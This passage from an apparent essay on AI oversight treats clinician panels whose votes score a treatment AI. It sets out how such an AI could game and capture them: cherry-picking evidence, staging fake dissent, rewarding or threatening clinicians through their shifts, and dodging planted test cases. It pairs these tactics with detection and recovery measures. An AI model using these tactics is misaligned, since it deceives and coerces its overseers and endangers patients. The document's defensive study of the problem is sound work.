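The clinicians' reasons matter too. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) discusses two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either might be lying, but two liars who hadn't conferred would be unlikely to invent the same story, so the testimonies together can be worth more than the sum of their separate weights. Likewise, if several clinicians examine a patient separately and all notice an odd detail that appears in no file, they most likely got it from the patient. But if they all repeat a phrase from the AI's summary, the hospital should count it as one piece of evidence.

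If a hospital automatically distrusted unanimous votes, the AI would have a reason to avoid them. An AI that can choose the vote count can make any count less reliable. For example, if a captured panel always voted seven to two, seven yes votes would mean a 96.8 percent chance of recovery, down from 99.9 percent.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

An AI that aims for votes can produce a Goodhart effect in several ways. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the effect, all of which can occur in the treatment programme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise their scheme.

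| Version | Why the measure fails | In the treatment programme |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated | The therapy with the highest approval rate has partly been lucky with its panels |
| Extremal | The correlation breaks down outside the usual range | Extreme doses remove every symptom but leave patients in a state the panel has never had to judge |
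| Causal | Raising the measure does not raise the goal | Summaries tend to be longer for healthier patients, so the AI writes longer ones for everybody |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure | The AI persuades or rewards five clinicians |

More independent votes reduce regressional Goodhart, and a statistician can also correct for it by discounting the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because it appears suddenly once the system optimises hard enough. Voting rules help most against adversarial Goodhart. They do little about the extremal or causal types, since honest and independent clinicians could all make the same mistake.

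*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal version with a model that learns to write longer answers because informative answers tend to be long. Its experiments were not expected to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models were too weak to deliberately manipulate the measure. Two years later, in the simulated therapy conversations described earlier, a trained model learned to identify the few users who would reward harmful advice.

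The damage from optimising a measure also depends on how wrong the measure can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which one holds depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. An honest panel that is sometimes a vote too generous produces mostly small gaps. Capture can produce an enormous one, so a designer should worry about it even if it is rare.

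### Telling knowledge from mere agreement

In 2013, the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions under which outsiders can infer from a consensus that experts know something. The experts should mean the same things by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence. Their agreement should appear to rest on several kinds of evidence. They should also come from varied social backgrounds, so that a shared interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain why they agree. If all three conditions hold, Miller argued, knowledge is the best explanation of the consensus.

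Finnur Dellsén argued in 2018 that when experts disagree about some questions, outsiders can have more reason to trust them where they agree. Experts who argue openly about some questions are probably not agreeing about others just to fit in. For example, a panel's agreement about a patient's heart is more credible if its members often split over tiredness.

Fazelpour and Fleisher make related points about the people who label data for AI systems. Agreement is generally stronger evidence when people reach it by different lines of reasoning, and people in socially similar groups are more likely to hide their doubts. Fazelpour and Fleisher also object to the common practice of keeping only the majority's label, because it can discard the views of the people who know most. In labelling hate speech, for instance, these may be members of the group under attack. Similarly, a hospital that recorded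 only its panel's majority verdict of "recovered" would lose the objection of the panel's one pain specialist.

An AI could imitate all of these signs. It could show scans to one clinician, questionnaire results to another and a video of the patient climbing stairs to a third, choosing the most favourable item of each kind. The clinicians would then cite different kinds of evidence, although the AI had selected all of it. The AI could also supply the shared vocabulary through its case files. Clinicians from varied backgrounds would be harder to sway with a single argument, but the AI can write a different argument for each.

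Imitating dissent is even easier. If a verdict takes five votes, the AI can leave up to four clinicians unpersuaded and still get the verdict it wants. It could also let the panel argue about patients whose verdicts it expects to lose. Outsiders who use Miller's or Dellsén's tests have to judge a consensus by how it looks, but a hospital can control how its panel reaches one. It can have three clinicians examine the patient and three others read records that the AI didn't select, and keep the two groups apart until they have voted. Agreement between the groups would then be much harder to fake.

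### How to buy a committee for three cents

An AI that needs five votes can try to persuade the experts or reward them. Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that corrupting a committee can cost almost nothing, though one might expect it to cost more than corrupting a single official.

In his example, a developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbours for a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale needs two votes. Suppose each neighbour would lose $10,000 if it went through. The developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that yes vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour's payoff depends on what the other two do:

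| Other neighbours who vote yes | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0.01 |
| 1 | $0 | $0.01 |
| 2 | −$10,000 | −$9,999.99 |

If neither or both of the others vote yes, the neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns a cent. If exactly one does, the neighbour's yes is decisive, and the developer makes up the whole loss and adds a cent. Voting yes is therefore better by one cent in every case, so all three vote yes. The sale needed only two votes, so nobody's vote was decisive, and the developer owes three cents in total while the neighbours lose $30,000.

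Promising each other to vote no wouldn't protect them, because each would still gain a cent by breaking the promise. The trick works for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. If all three had to agree, every yes vote would be decisive and the developer would have to pay everyone in full.

This assumes that the neighbours believe the developer would pay the $10,000, cannot sign enforceable contracts with each other, and care only about the outcome and the money. If each of them also minded voting yes against their conscience as much as losing $1,000, the developer would have to pay about $3,000.

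The developer also has to see how each neighbour voted. With a secret ballot, the developer can base payments only on whether the sale passes. Dal Bó shows that the developer must then fully compensate two neighbours, at a cost of about $20,000. On a panel of nine with simple majority voting, a buyer would have to compensate five members. A secret ballot works only if members cannot prove how they voted, since someone with proof could still sell their vote.

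Dal Bó recommends secret votes only in some settings. In his model, public votes are just as safe when well-informed people can remove members and the members have enough to lose from voting badly in front of them. Public votes also let the public replace corrupt members and keep honest ones. Few patients or voters could tell whether a clinician had judged a borderline recovery correctly, so public votes would probably discipline a medical panel less well than a legislature.

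An AI may have no money to offer, but it might control things clinicians want, such as help with research or a convenient timetable. It could also use threats. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) point out in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* that someone able to punish every no vote may never have to punish anyone, because all the members comply. An AI that draws up the clinicians' shifts should therefore not see their votes. These models are little help in understanding a clinician who votes yes because a misleading file convinced her, since she doesn't think she is giving anything up.

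### How many votes to require

The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa escaped conviction at a trial in 1962, and investigators later found that he had tampered with the jury. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, note some odd features of his method. His middlemen approached as many jurors as they could and offered small bribes. One juror was content with a promise that Hoffa would support his promotion. Hoffa made little effort to hide his offers, and kept making them after a juror had reported one.

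Their model explains why this might work even if the buyer can't pay extra for decisive votes. For example, three members dislike a proposal that needs two votes to pass. Each would lose between 0 and 1 if it passed, with every amount equally likely, and only that member knows the amount. To be certain of winning by paying only two members, the buyer has to offer each of them 1, the largest possible loss, because each knows the proposal can't pass without their vote. The total cost is 2.

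If she openly offers to pay all three, each member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly one of the others votes yes. Suppose members accept when their loss is below some cutoff v. The chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2v(1 − v), so a member whose loss is v expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This expected loss is largest, at 8/27, when v is 2/3. Paying each member slightly more than 8/27 is therefore enough to win over all three, for a total of about 8/9, which is less than half the cost of paying two. Bribing the third member makes the other two cheaper to bribe, because each vote is then less likely to decide the outcome.

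The formula in the published version also gives the cost of capturing larger panels. The table uses it for a panel of nine and compares that cost with how often an honest panel would approve a recovered patient, if each clinician is right 80 percent of the time.

| Yes votes required | Cost when the buyer sees each vote | Cost when the buyer sees only the verdict | Recovered patients an honest panel approves |
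|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 5 | 98% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 6 | 91% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 7 | 74% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 8 | 44% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 13% |

Hiding individual votes protects against capture better than raising the threshold does. With five votes required, hiding votes nearly quadruples the cost of capture without making the panel reject more recovered patients. The exact vote count should stay hidden too, since Louis-Sidois and Musolff give an example where payments tied to the count were cheaper than payments tied only to the result. The hospital still needs the count to spot suspicious unanimity, so it could give the count to an auditor and only the verdict to the AI.

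The buyer also has to make her offers publicly. If she approaches members privately, they have no reason to believe she is paying more members than she needs, so she has to offer each the full 1. A hospital should therefore make it hard for the AI to show one clinician that the others have already agreed. Dal Bó's scheme would still work in private, because each member does better by voting yes whatever the others do.

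Requiring unanimity gives the strongest protection, but an honest panel would then approve only 13 percent of recovered patients. An honest clinician might also ignore her own doubts, reasoning that her vote matters only if the other eight have said yes, in which case they are probably right. Unanimity might suit a decision like starting a chemical plant, where wrongly refusing only causes delay. For patients, requiring six or seven votes out of nine may be a better compromise.

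Dal Bó considers letting members switch to unanimity when they suspect a bribe. If all of them must agree to the switch, the buyer can block it by fully compensating one member. If any member can demand it, the buyer has to compensate everyone, but any member can then block any proposal.

Larger panels help less than one might expect. In this model, capturing a 99-member panel that decides by simple majority would cost about 4.0, only three times as much as capturing a nine-member panel. Adding members while still requiring five votes would lower the cost. Having members vote in turn rather than all at once raises the cost of capturing a majority from 1.3 to 1.8 for panels of nine, but lowers it from about 4.0 to 2.0 for panels of 99. Even on a small panel, the risk of a cascade is probably a good reason to vote all at once.

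The evidence on diversity is weaker than the 2019 working paper by Louis-Sidois and Musolff suggests. In it, they recommended choosing members with varied backgrounds and requiring a demanding majority, so that buyers would have to spend more. They no longer recommend this in the abstract or conclusion of the published version. They say instead that a buyer will bribe more members when the members are more varied, which doesn't necessarily mean paying more in total.

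Whether diversity makes the panel more expensive to bribe depends on how well similar members can coordinate. In the published version's examples, three varied members cost 8/9, or about 0.89. Three identical members, each of whom would lose exactly 0.5, cost 0.75 if they all have to follow the same strategy, but 1 if one can accept the bribe while the other two refuse. Varied methods and training are still worth having because they make shared mistakes less likely.

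### When software pays out on a vote

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, lets an outside group settle disputes about results. The group is made up of people who hold a digital token called UMA. They vote on the correct answer, with more tokens giving more votes. The software pays out according to the vote, so this is in effect a form of constitutive deference.

In March 2025, one of these markets had about $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The token holders voted yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Press reports at the time said that one large holder had used three accounts to cast around a quarter of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question, but it gave no refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

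UMA keeps votes hidden until voting closes, which limits copying and makes it harder to pay for votes as people cast them. But it can't stop anyone, including people who have bet on the answer, from buying the voting tokens. Having many voters offers little protection when a few own much of the vote. If one holder had a quarter of the votes and thousands of independent people held the rest, the total would be no more reliable than a panel of 16 equal members.

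The system also rewards voters who side with the winning answer and penalises those who don't. That gives people a reason to study the question, but also to guess how a large holder will vote and vote the same way. A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so others must also have voted yes. We can't tell from the result whether they thought yes was correct, expected it to win or had bet on it.

The dispute shows what can happen when a program treats a vote as final, but the voters were people, so it is not evidence that an AI would behave the same way. A hospital could wait briefly before a verdict affects the AI's score and allow an appeal to clinicians who had no part in the vote. It should also give each clinician one vote that nobody can sell or transfer.

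### Fixing how often the panel says yes

Another way to reduce the gain from swaying the panel is to decide in advance how many patients it will approve. Economists call this a quota rule. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive who has to cut staff and relies on a manager's evaluations. The manager wants the firm to do well, but also cares about the size of his own division. If the number of dismissals depends on his evaluations, he may design them to protect that size. If the executive commits to dismissing 10 percent whatever the evaluations show, the manager can't affect the number. That leaves his interest in identifying the right people, which is what the executive wants.

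The alternatives to a quota rule are less reliable. If the executive simply makes the best decision on the evidence he receives, a biased manager may do best by telling him nothing, and in the worst case the executive loses the whole value of the information. He could also demand the best possible evaluation and threaten the manager with the result the manager likes least, but this works only if the executive knows which evaluations are possible and what the manager wants. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when he knows neither, a quota rule gives the best guarantee under several standard measures of worst-case performance.

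However, the quota will sometimes be wrong. A panel that must approve 60 patients in every 100 will have to approve at least ten who are still ill if only 50 have recovered, and turn away at least ten who are well if 70 have. The best quota balances these two errors.

A quota would be a bad choice for the AI that runs the treatment programme. The manager in the model only supplies evidence, while the AI also determines how many patients get better. If its score is the number of approvals, it would get 60 points whether it healed everyone or nobody, so it would have no reason to treat anyone. Its goal also differs from the manager's, because he cares about the firm as well as his division. Under a quota, an AI that cares only about the number of approvals would have no reason to either mislead or inform the panel.

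Dividing a fixed number of approvals among several hospitals would restore the incentive to heal patients, but also the incentive to mislead the panel, since each AI could take approvals from the others. A quota works better when one AI treats the patients and another, with no responsibility for treatment, prepares their files. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of an AI whose rewards depend on the style of its output, which fits their assumptions because its bias doesn't depend on the facts it reports.

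A quota helps much less when the bias depends on the facts. Suppose the AI that prepares the files gains by getting the sickest patients approved, because they are the most expensive to keep treating. A quota limits how many patients the panel approves, but the AI can still make the sickest look like the healthiest. Bergemann and colleagues find that a quota is still the best rule in the worst case, but the executive or panel has to set it using only the minimum evidence that is sure to be available. If a panel can't count on any evidence, it has to approve all the patients or none.

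## Checking whether the panel has been captured, and what to do then

To check whether its AI has captured the panel of clinicians, a hospital has to compare the panel's verdicts with something the AI has not influenced, such as cases with known answers, a second panel's opinions, patient deaths, or the panel's own verdicts from years ago. A rising approval rate is not enough, because it could rise whether the AI is healing more patients or just swaying more of the clinicians.

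### Cases with known answers

Since 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center has tested its analysts with fake cases that look real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a suspect and prepare evidence, such as blood with a known alcohol content. They submit it through the police property room in the name of a real officer. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

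Some analysts had noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer's, or that a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never handled that gun. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. It then uses their reasons for suspecting a test to make later ones more realistic. It aims for tests to equal about 5 percent of each section's casework.

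A panel that makes no errors can still avoid one kind of verdict more than another. In *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory's firearms examiners never declared a false match and never ruled out a true one, but answered "inconclusive" for 31 percent of true matches and 74 percent of true non-matches. The laboratory accepts that answer when the marks on a bullet are poor, and it had made some tests hard on purpose. A hospital should still record such answers, because a lenient panel might postpone its verdicts on sick patients instead of refusing them.

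The hospital could plant old files among the panel's cases, using former patients from elsewhere whose later health it knows. Suppose it plants the files of 25 patients who were still ill. The honest panel in the earlier example, which wrongly approved 20 percent of such patients, would approve about five, give or take two. A panel that had come to approve 60 percent would approve about 15, which is easy to notice. One that had drifted to 30 percent would approve seven or eight, which an honest panel could easily do by chance.

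With planted cases, we can therefore detect large changes in how the panel judges clear cases, but we learn little about how it judges borderline patients, because nobody knows the right answer for them. We also learn little about the AI's files if someone else wrote the planted ones. To test the files, independent doctors could thoroughly examine some of the AI's own patients before the AI presents them to the panel. The AI must not learn which patients these are, or it could treat them differently, as the model in the therapy experiment did with susceptible users.

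### A held-out panel

A held-out panel judges some of the same cases as the main panel, but the hospital keeps it away from the AI and does not use its verdicts in the AI's goal. The engineers who repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat did a similar job.

Suppose the main panel approves 80 of 100 patients and the held-out panel approves 65 of 100. If the panels judged different patients, the standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100), or 6.2 percentage points. The 15-point gap is then about 2.4 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. A 3-point gap, such as 80 percent against 77 percent, would need roughly 1,500 patients per panel to reach two standard errors.

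The hospital can do better by giving both panels the same patients, so that neither gets a healthier group by chance. Only their disagreements are evidence of which panel is more lenient. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients are approved only by the main panel, and 5 only by the held-out panel. If the panels were equally lenient, those 25 disagreements would be like fair coin tosses, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √25, or 5. The actual difference is 15, or three standard errors. In general, if b patients are approved only by the main panel and c only by the held-out panel, the difference is (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors.

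The benefit of pairing depends on how often the panels agree:

| Patients on whom the panels disagree | Patients needed for a 3-point gap to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 34%, as often as by chance | 1,500 |
| 23% | 1,020 |
| 10% | 440 |
| 5% | 220 |

The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, have measured how often honest panels disagree. In 2014 they sent about 170 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the organisers duplicated a random tenth of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and supervisors. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the organisers gave the copies identification numbers from withdrawn submissions so that nobody could spot them.

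The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions. A higher bar would have made the choice more arbitrary, since the committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and only three were the same.

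When Beygelzimer and colleagues later asked the committees' leaders about papers on which the two committees had disagreed, the leaders called the paper borderline in 48 percent of responses and said the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. Some authors had also replied more carefully to the committee that gave them higher scores, which may have affected the results. An AI that knew which panel's decision counted could likewise prepare its files more carefully for that panel.

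Honest committees disagree this often, so a hospital shouldn't treat disagreement alone as a sign of capture. It matters more whether the disagreements lean in one direction. In the experiment, 107 of the 203 split decisions favoured the original copy and 96 favoured the duplicate. That difference is only 0.8 standard errors, so there is no sign that either set of committees was more lenient.

A held-out panel can show that two groups apply different standards, but not why. In *Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists*, prostate cancer specialists regraded 1,325 biopsies that outside pathologists had already graded. They changed the grade in 452 cases, raising it in 359 and lowering it in 93. That imbalance is about 12.5 standard errors, so the two groups clearly applied different standards. But the likely cause was the specialists'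 greater experience, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone had captured the outside pathologists.

Comparing the panel with a held-out panel can also miss capture entirely. If the AI has shaped the textbooks the whole profession uses, it may raise both panels' approval rates from 65 to 80 percent, leaving no gap between them. To guard against this, the hospital could draw the held-out panel from another country, or from clinicians who trained before the AI arrived and examine patients without reading its files. Using AI models as the held-out panel would be cheaper, and *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can agree with each other far more than human committees do. But models that learned from the same texts may agree because they share the same mistakes.

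The held-out panel also stops being independent if the hospital retrains the AI until the gap disappears. The AI could then learn to persuade both panels. The hospital should keep the held-out verdicts out of training and replace the panel regularly.

### Outcomes that need no judgment

Some events happen regardless of what the panel thinks. American regulators have flagged transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. According to Akin and Heumann (2026), flagged centres faced a rigorous review and could lose their contract with Medicare, the public health insurer, or close.

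A hospital could track deaths, readmissions and returns to work among the patients its panel has approved. Suppose 10 percent of recovered patients return to hospital within a year, and 40 percent of those approved while still ill do. In the earlier example, 87 percent of the honest panel's approved patients had recovered, so about 14 percent of its approved patients would be readmitted. Flattery reduced the recovered share to 70 percent, which would raise the readmission rate to about 19 percent. To distinguish these rates at two standard errors, the hospital would need more than 400 approved patients from before the flattery and as many from after, and it would have to wait a year for the results.

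Checking patient outcomes can catch an AI that has influenced the whole profession, because a death is recorded as a death whatever clinicians have learned. But this check is slow and misses patients who stay ill at home. Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the panel. A recession could keep healthy people out of work, and a hospital that admitted older patients would see more deaths even with a perfect panel, so the check has to compare patients of similar age and illness.

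The AI can influence some outcomes too. Because it books appointments, it could reduce readmissions by making appointments hard to get. The hospital should take its outcome data from national death records and from other hospitals' admissions. If the hospital uses these outcomes to decide when to stop trusting the panel, the AI also gains by avoiding frail patients, even if the outcomes don't count directly towards its score.

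Later evidence can also help settle which of two panels was right. In the prostate study, this comparison was possible for 65 patients whose biopsy grade the specialists had changed and who had surgery at the specialists' hospital. The grade of the surgical tissue matched the specialists' biopsy grade in 32 cases and the outside pathologists' in eight. The comparison still depends on judgment, because a pathologist has to grade the surgical tissue, and one from the same hospital might share the specialists' habits.

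### Has the standard moved?

The hospital can also take cases the panel judged years ago, change the names and dates, and mix them into the panel's current work. The facts are otherwise the same, so if the panel now approves many patients it once refused, its standard has probably changed.

A few reversals don't prove that a panel has been captured. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an old experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had already accepted them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Reviewers rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review again, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The journals' standards are unlikely to have risen that much in so short a time, so many of the rejections were probably due to inconsistent reviewing. A hospital should therefore look for reversals that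 mostly go one way.

Even a steady change in one direction may reflect learning rather than capture. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of changes in prostate diagnosis, includes a study in which one specialist re-read 1,858 biopsies from 1990 to 1992 about a decade later. The specialist raised the scores of 171 of the 454 biopsies originally scored 6 on the Gleason scale, which rates how aggressive a cancer looks. *The importance of histopathologic review of biopsies in patients with prostate cancer* reports that an international society of pathologists published stricter criteria for part of the scale in 2005. The specialist had finished re-reading the biopsies by 2004, so practice may have changed before the written rules did. The specialist may also have been more skilled than the original readers.

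Drift alone therefore doesn't prove capture, and scholars of regulation have often treated similarly weak evidence as proof. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

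The hospital would need several kinds of evidence to tell learning from capture:

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the change | Independent research published before verdicts changed | Arguments that appear mainly in the AI's files |
| Held-out panel | Changes in the same direction | Keeps the old standard |
| Patients the AI did not treat | Verdicts change for them too | Verdicts stay the same |
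| Newly approved patients | Do as well as those approved before | Relapse more often |
| Cases judged without the AI's files | The change remains | The change shrinks |

If the AI has influenced the whole profession, most of this evidence will look the same as if the experts had learned something. The held-out panel's views will change too, and clinicians will apply the new standard to everyone, with or without the AI's files. The hospital then has to rely mainly on patients' later health and on whether the AI supplied the research behind the change.

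A hospital may learn more from its clinicians' reasons than from their votes. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) used a language model to split 2,319 reviews from the 2021 conference experiment into separate claims, and compared the issues the two committees raised. The hospital could use the same method to check whether its main panel keeps mentioning facts that the held-out panel never thinks important, but it should not use the AI under suspicion to do this.

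### Who may stop the AI relying on the panel

The hospital's power to suspend the panel should not depend on the panel or the AI. Clinicians who have absorbed a lenient standard believe their verdicts are right, so they have no reason to report a problem. The AI could gain if the hospital suspended a strict panel or kept a lenient one. The evidence should not depend on the panel or the AI either, since an AI that selects the test cases or compiles the readmission figures can influence the decision without having a formal say.

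Outsiders who check for capture have weaknesses too. In a ProMarket essay on who could assess whether an agency is captured, Carpenter says courts are poorly suited to the task, inspectors general may be too busy, and universities depend on money from governments and companies. He notes that there is no agreement on the warning signs, and suggests that an executive order could set clear criteria in advance.

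Before the AI starts work, a hospital could set a numerical rule for when to stop relying on the panel. Suppose an independent auditor compares the main and held-out panels every month and suspends the AI's reliance on new verdicts whenever the main panel is at least two standard errors more lenient. Even if both panels apply the same standard, chance would cause at least one suspension in about 24 percent of years. A limit of three standard errors would reduce that to about 1.6 percent, but smaller changes would take longer to detect. The auditor could use the lower limit to order more test cases and the higher one to suspend.

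Complaints should lead to a check, but not an automatic suspension. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses data on 41 rules and guidance documents from the US drug regulator to argue that people who lose a policy decision are more likely to call the process captured. Patients whom the panel refuses to discharge, or a company that sells a rival AI, might do the same.

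A clinician who reports her suspicions about colleagues also needs protection. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a case in which the suspect can punish whoever reports them. If the auditor investigates only after a complaint, any investigation reveals that someone complained. An AI that draws up the clinicians' shifts could then punish the likely informant with bad shifts. The auditor can make this harder by also investigating at random.

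### Suspension and recovery

Patients still need treatment after the auditor suspends the AI's reliance on new verdicts, so human doctors could take over decisions about discharge while the AI continues under the last treatment rules that passed the checks. The AI should not earn points from the panel's new verdicts, but a score of zero for the period would encourage it to hide signs of capture. Giving it points regardless of patients' health would encourage it to cause a suspension. The hospital could instead hold the cases from this period and score them later, once a trusted panel has judged them.

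The hospital then needs an earlier standard to return to. It should keep the original written definition of recovery, with sample cases and the panel's reasons, where the AI cannot alter them. It can go back to the last version that passed all the checks, and independent clinicians can then decide which later changes reflect real discoveries. If the AI learned from the suspect verdicts, the hospital may also have to restore a copy of the AI from before that period, because the current one could keep the habits that swayed the old panel.

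Reopening past cases will help some patients and trouble others. The flattered panel in the earlier example approved 81 of 100 patients, and 24 of those 81 were still ill. If an honest panel re-examined all 81, and its errors were independent of the old panel's, it would find about 19 of the 24 but wrongly recall about six of the 57 who had recovered. The hospital should start with the patients a missed illness could harm most. It should also cancel the points earned for false recoveries, so that the AI doesn't benefit from having influenced the panel.

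If misleading files swayed the clinicians, the hospital may not need to replace them. *Review by urological pathologists improves the accuracy of Gleason grading* (Nakai, Tanaka et al., 2015) describes how two specialists re-graded biopsies from 755 patients and returned the results to the general pathologists who had graded them first. The general pathologists became more accurate. A hospital could give its panel similar feedback, but it should not use the held-out panel's verdicts, because the main panel might learn to imitate them, making a comparison of the two panels less informative.

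If retraining fails, the hospital should draw new members from clinicians whom the AI has not taught or helped, and the body that suspended the panel should not choose them. Anyone who can both dismiss experts and appoint their successors can capture the panel without the AI's help. *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (2022) examines how presidents, including Donald Trump, have interfered in scientific decisions at the American drug regulator, and argues that such interference, when covert, can mislead the public and put health at risk.

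Most of these remedies would come too late for a chemical plant, so the designer should run the checks before the panel's verdict takes effect, even if that delays the plant's opening.

### Who judges the judges

An AI could also influence the auditor, whoever checks the auditor, and so on. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) proposed a circle of oversight, in which B monitors A, C monitors how B monitors A, and A monitors C.

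Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that a circle of monitors invites collusion, because each monitor has some power over their own monitor. He shows that an endless chain has a similar problem. In his model, investigating costs money, and a monitor who discovers wrongdoing can hide it for a bribe. Suppose a monitor would earn $100 for reporting a colleague, who would then be fined $150. Both do better if the colleague pays the monitor $120 to stay silent. To prevent this, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine.

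But a large reward also tempts monitors to accuse people without investigating them. To deter that, the next monitor in the chain must be able to get false accusers fined heavily, so that monitor needs a large reward too. Strulovici proves that when investigations can miss wrongdoing, the rewards have to keep growing along the chain. For example, if investigations find wrongdoing half the time and the largest affordable reward is ten times the cost of an investigation, his formula requires rewards to grow by at least 5 percent at each step, which would pass the limit within about 45 steps. The monitor at that point stops investigating honestly. The monitor before it then no longer faces an honest check and stops too, and so on back to the start of the chain.

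This result assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal. Strulovici takes the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on people who behave ethically. A hospital may therefore gain more from a few monitors who care about patients than from many layers of monitors who care only about their pay.

Planting cases with known answers shortens the chain of monitors, because nobody else has to judge the panel's answers. Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract based on a similar idea, in which an employer sometimes secretly asks a worker to misbehave and pays the monitor for noticing. Strulovici points out that this fails if the employer and the worker conspire. A hospital that wants high approval rates could likewise warn the panel about the planted cases, so an outside body should prepare the cases.

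Using several bodies with different weaknesses can also make capture more difficult. Strulovici suggests that having more than one monitor at each level might make collusion harder, though the monitors would then have to agree on their findings. To avoid detection, an AI that had swayed the panel would still have to deceive a foreign held-out panel, recognise the planted patients and alter the death records. If each of these three checks misses capture 30 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time.

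Adding more checks has limited value if they share a weakness. Suppose all three checks rely on the same records office, and there is a 10 percent chance that the office has been bribed, which would disable all of them. The chance of missing capture then rises to about 12 percent, and adding more checks that rely on that office cannot bring it below 10 percent.
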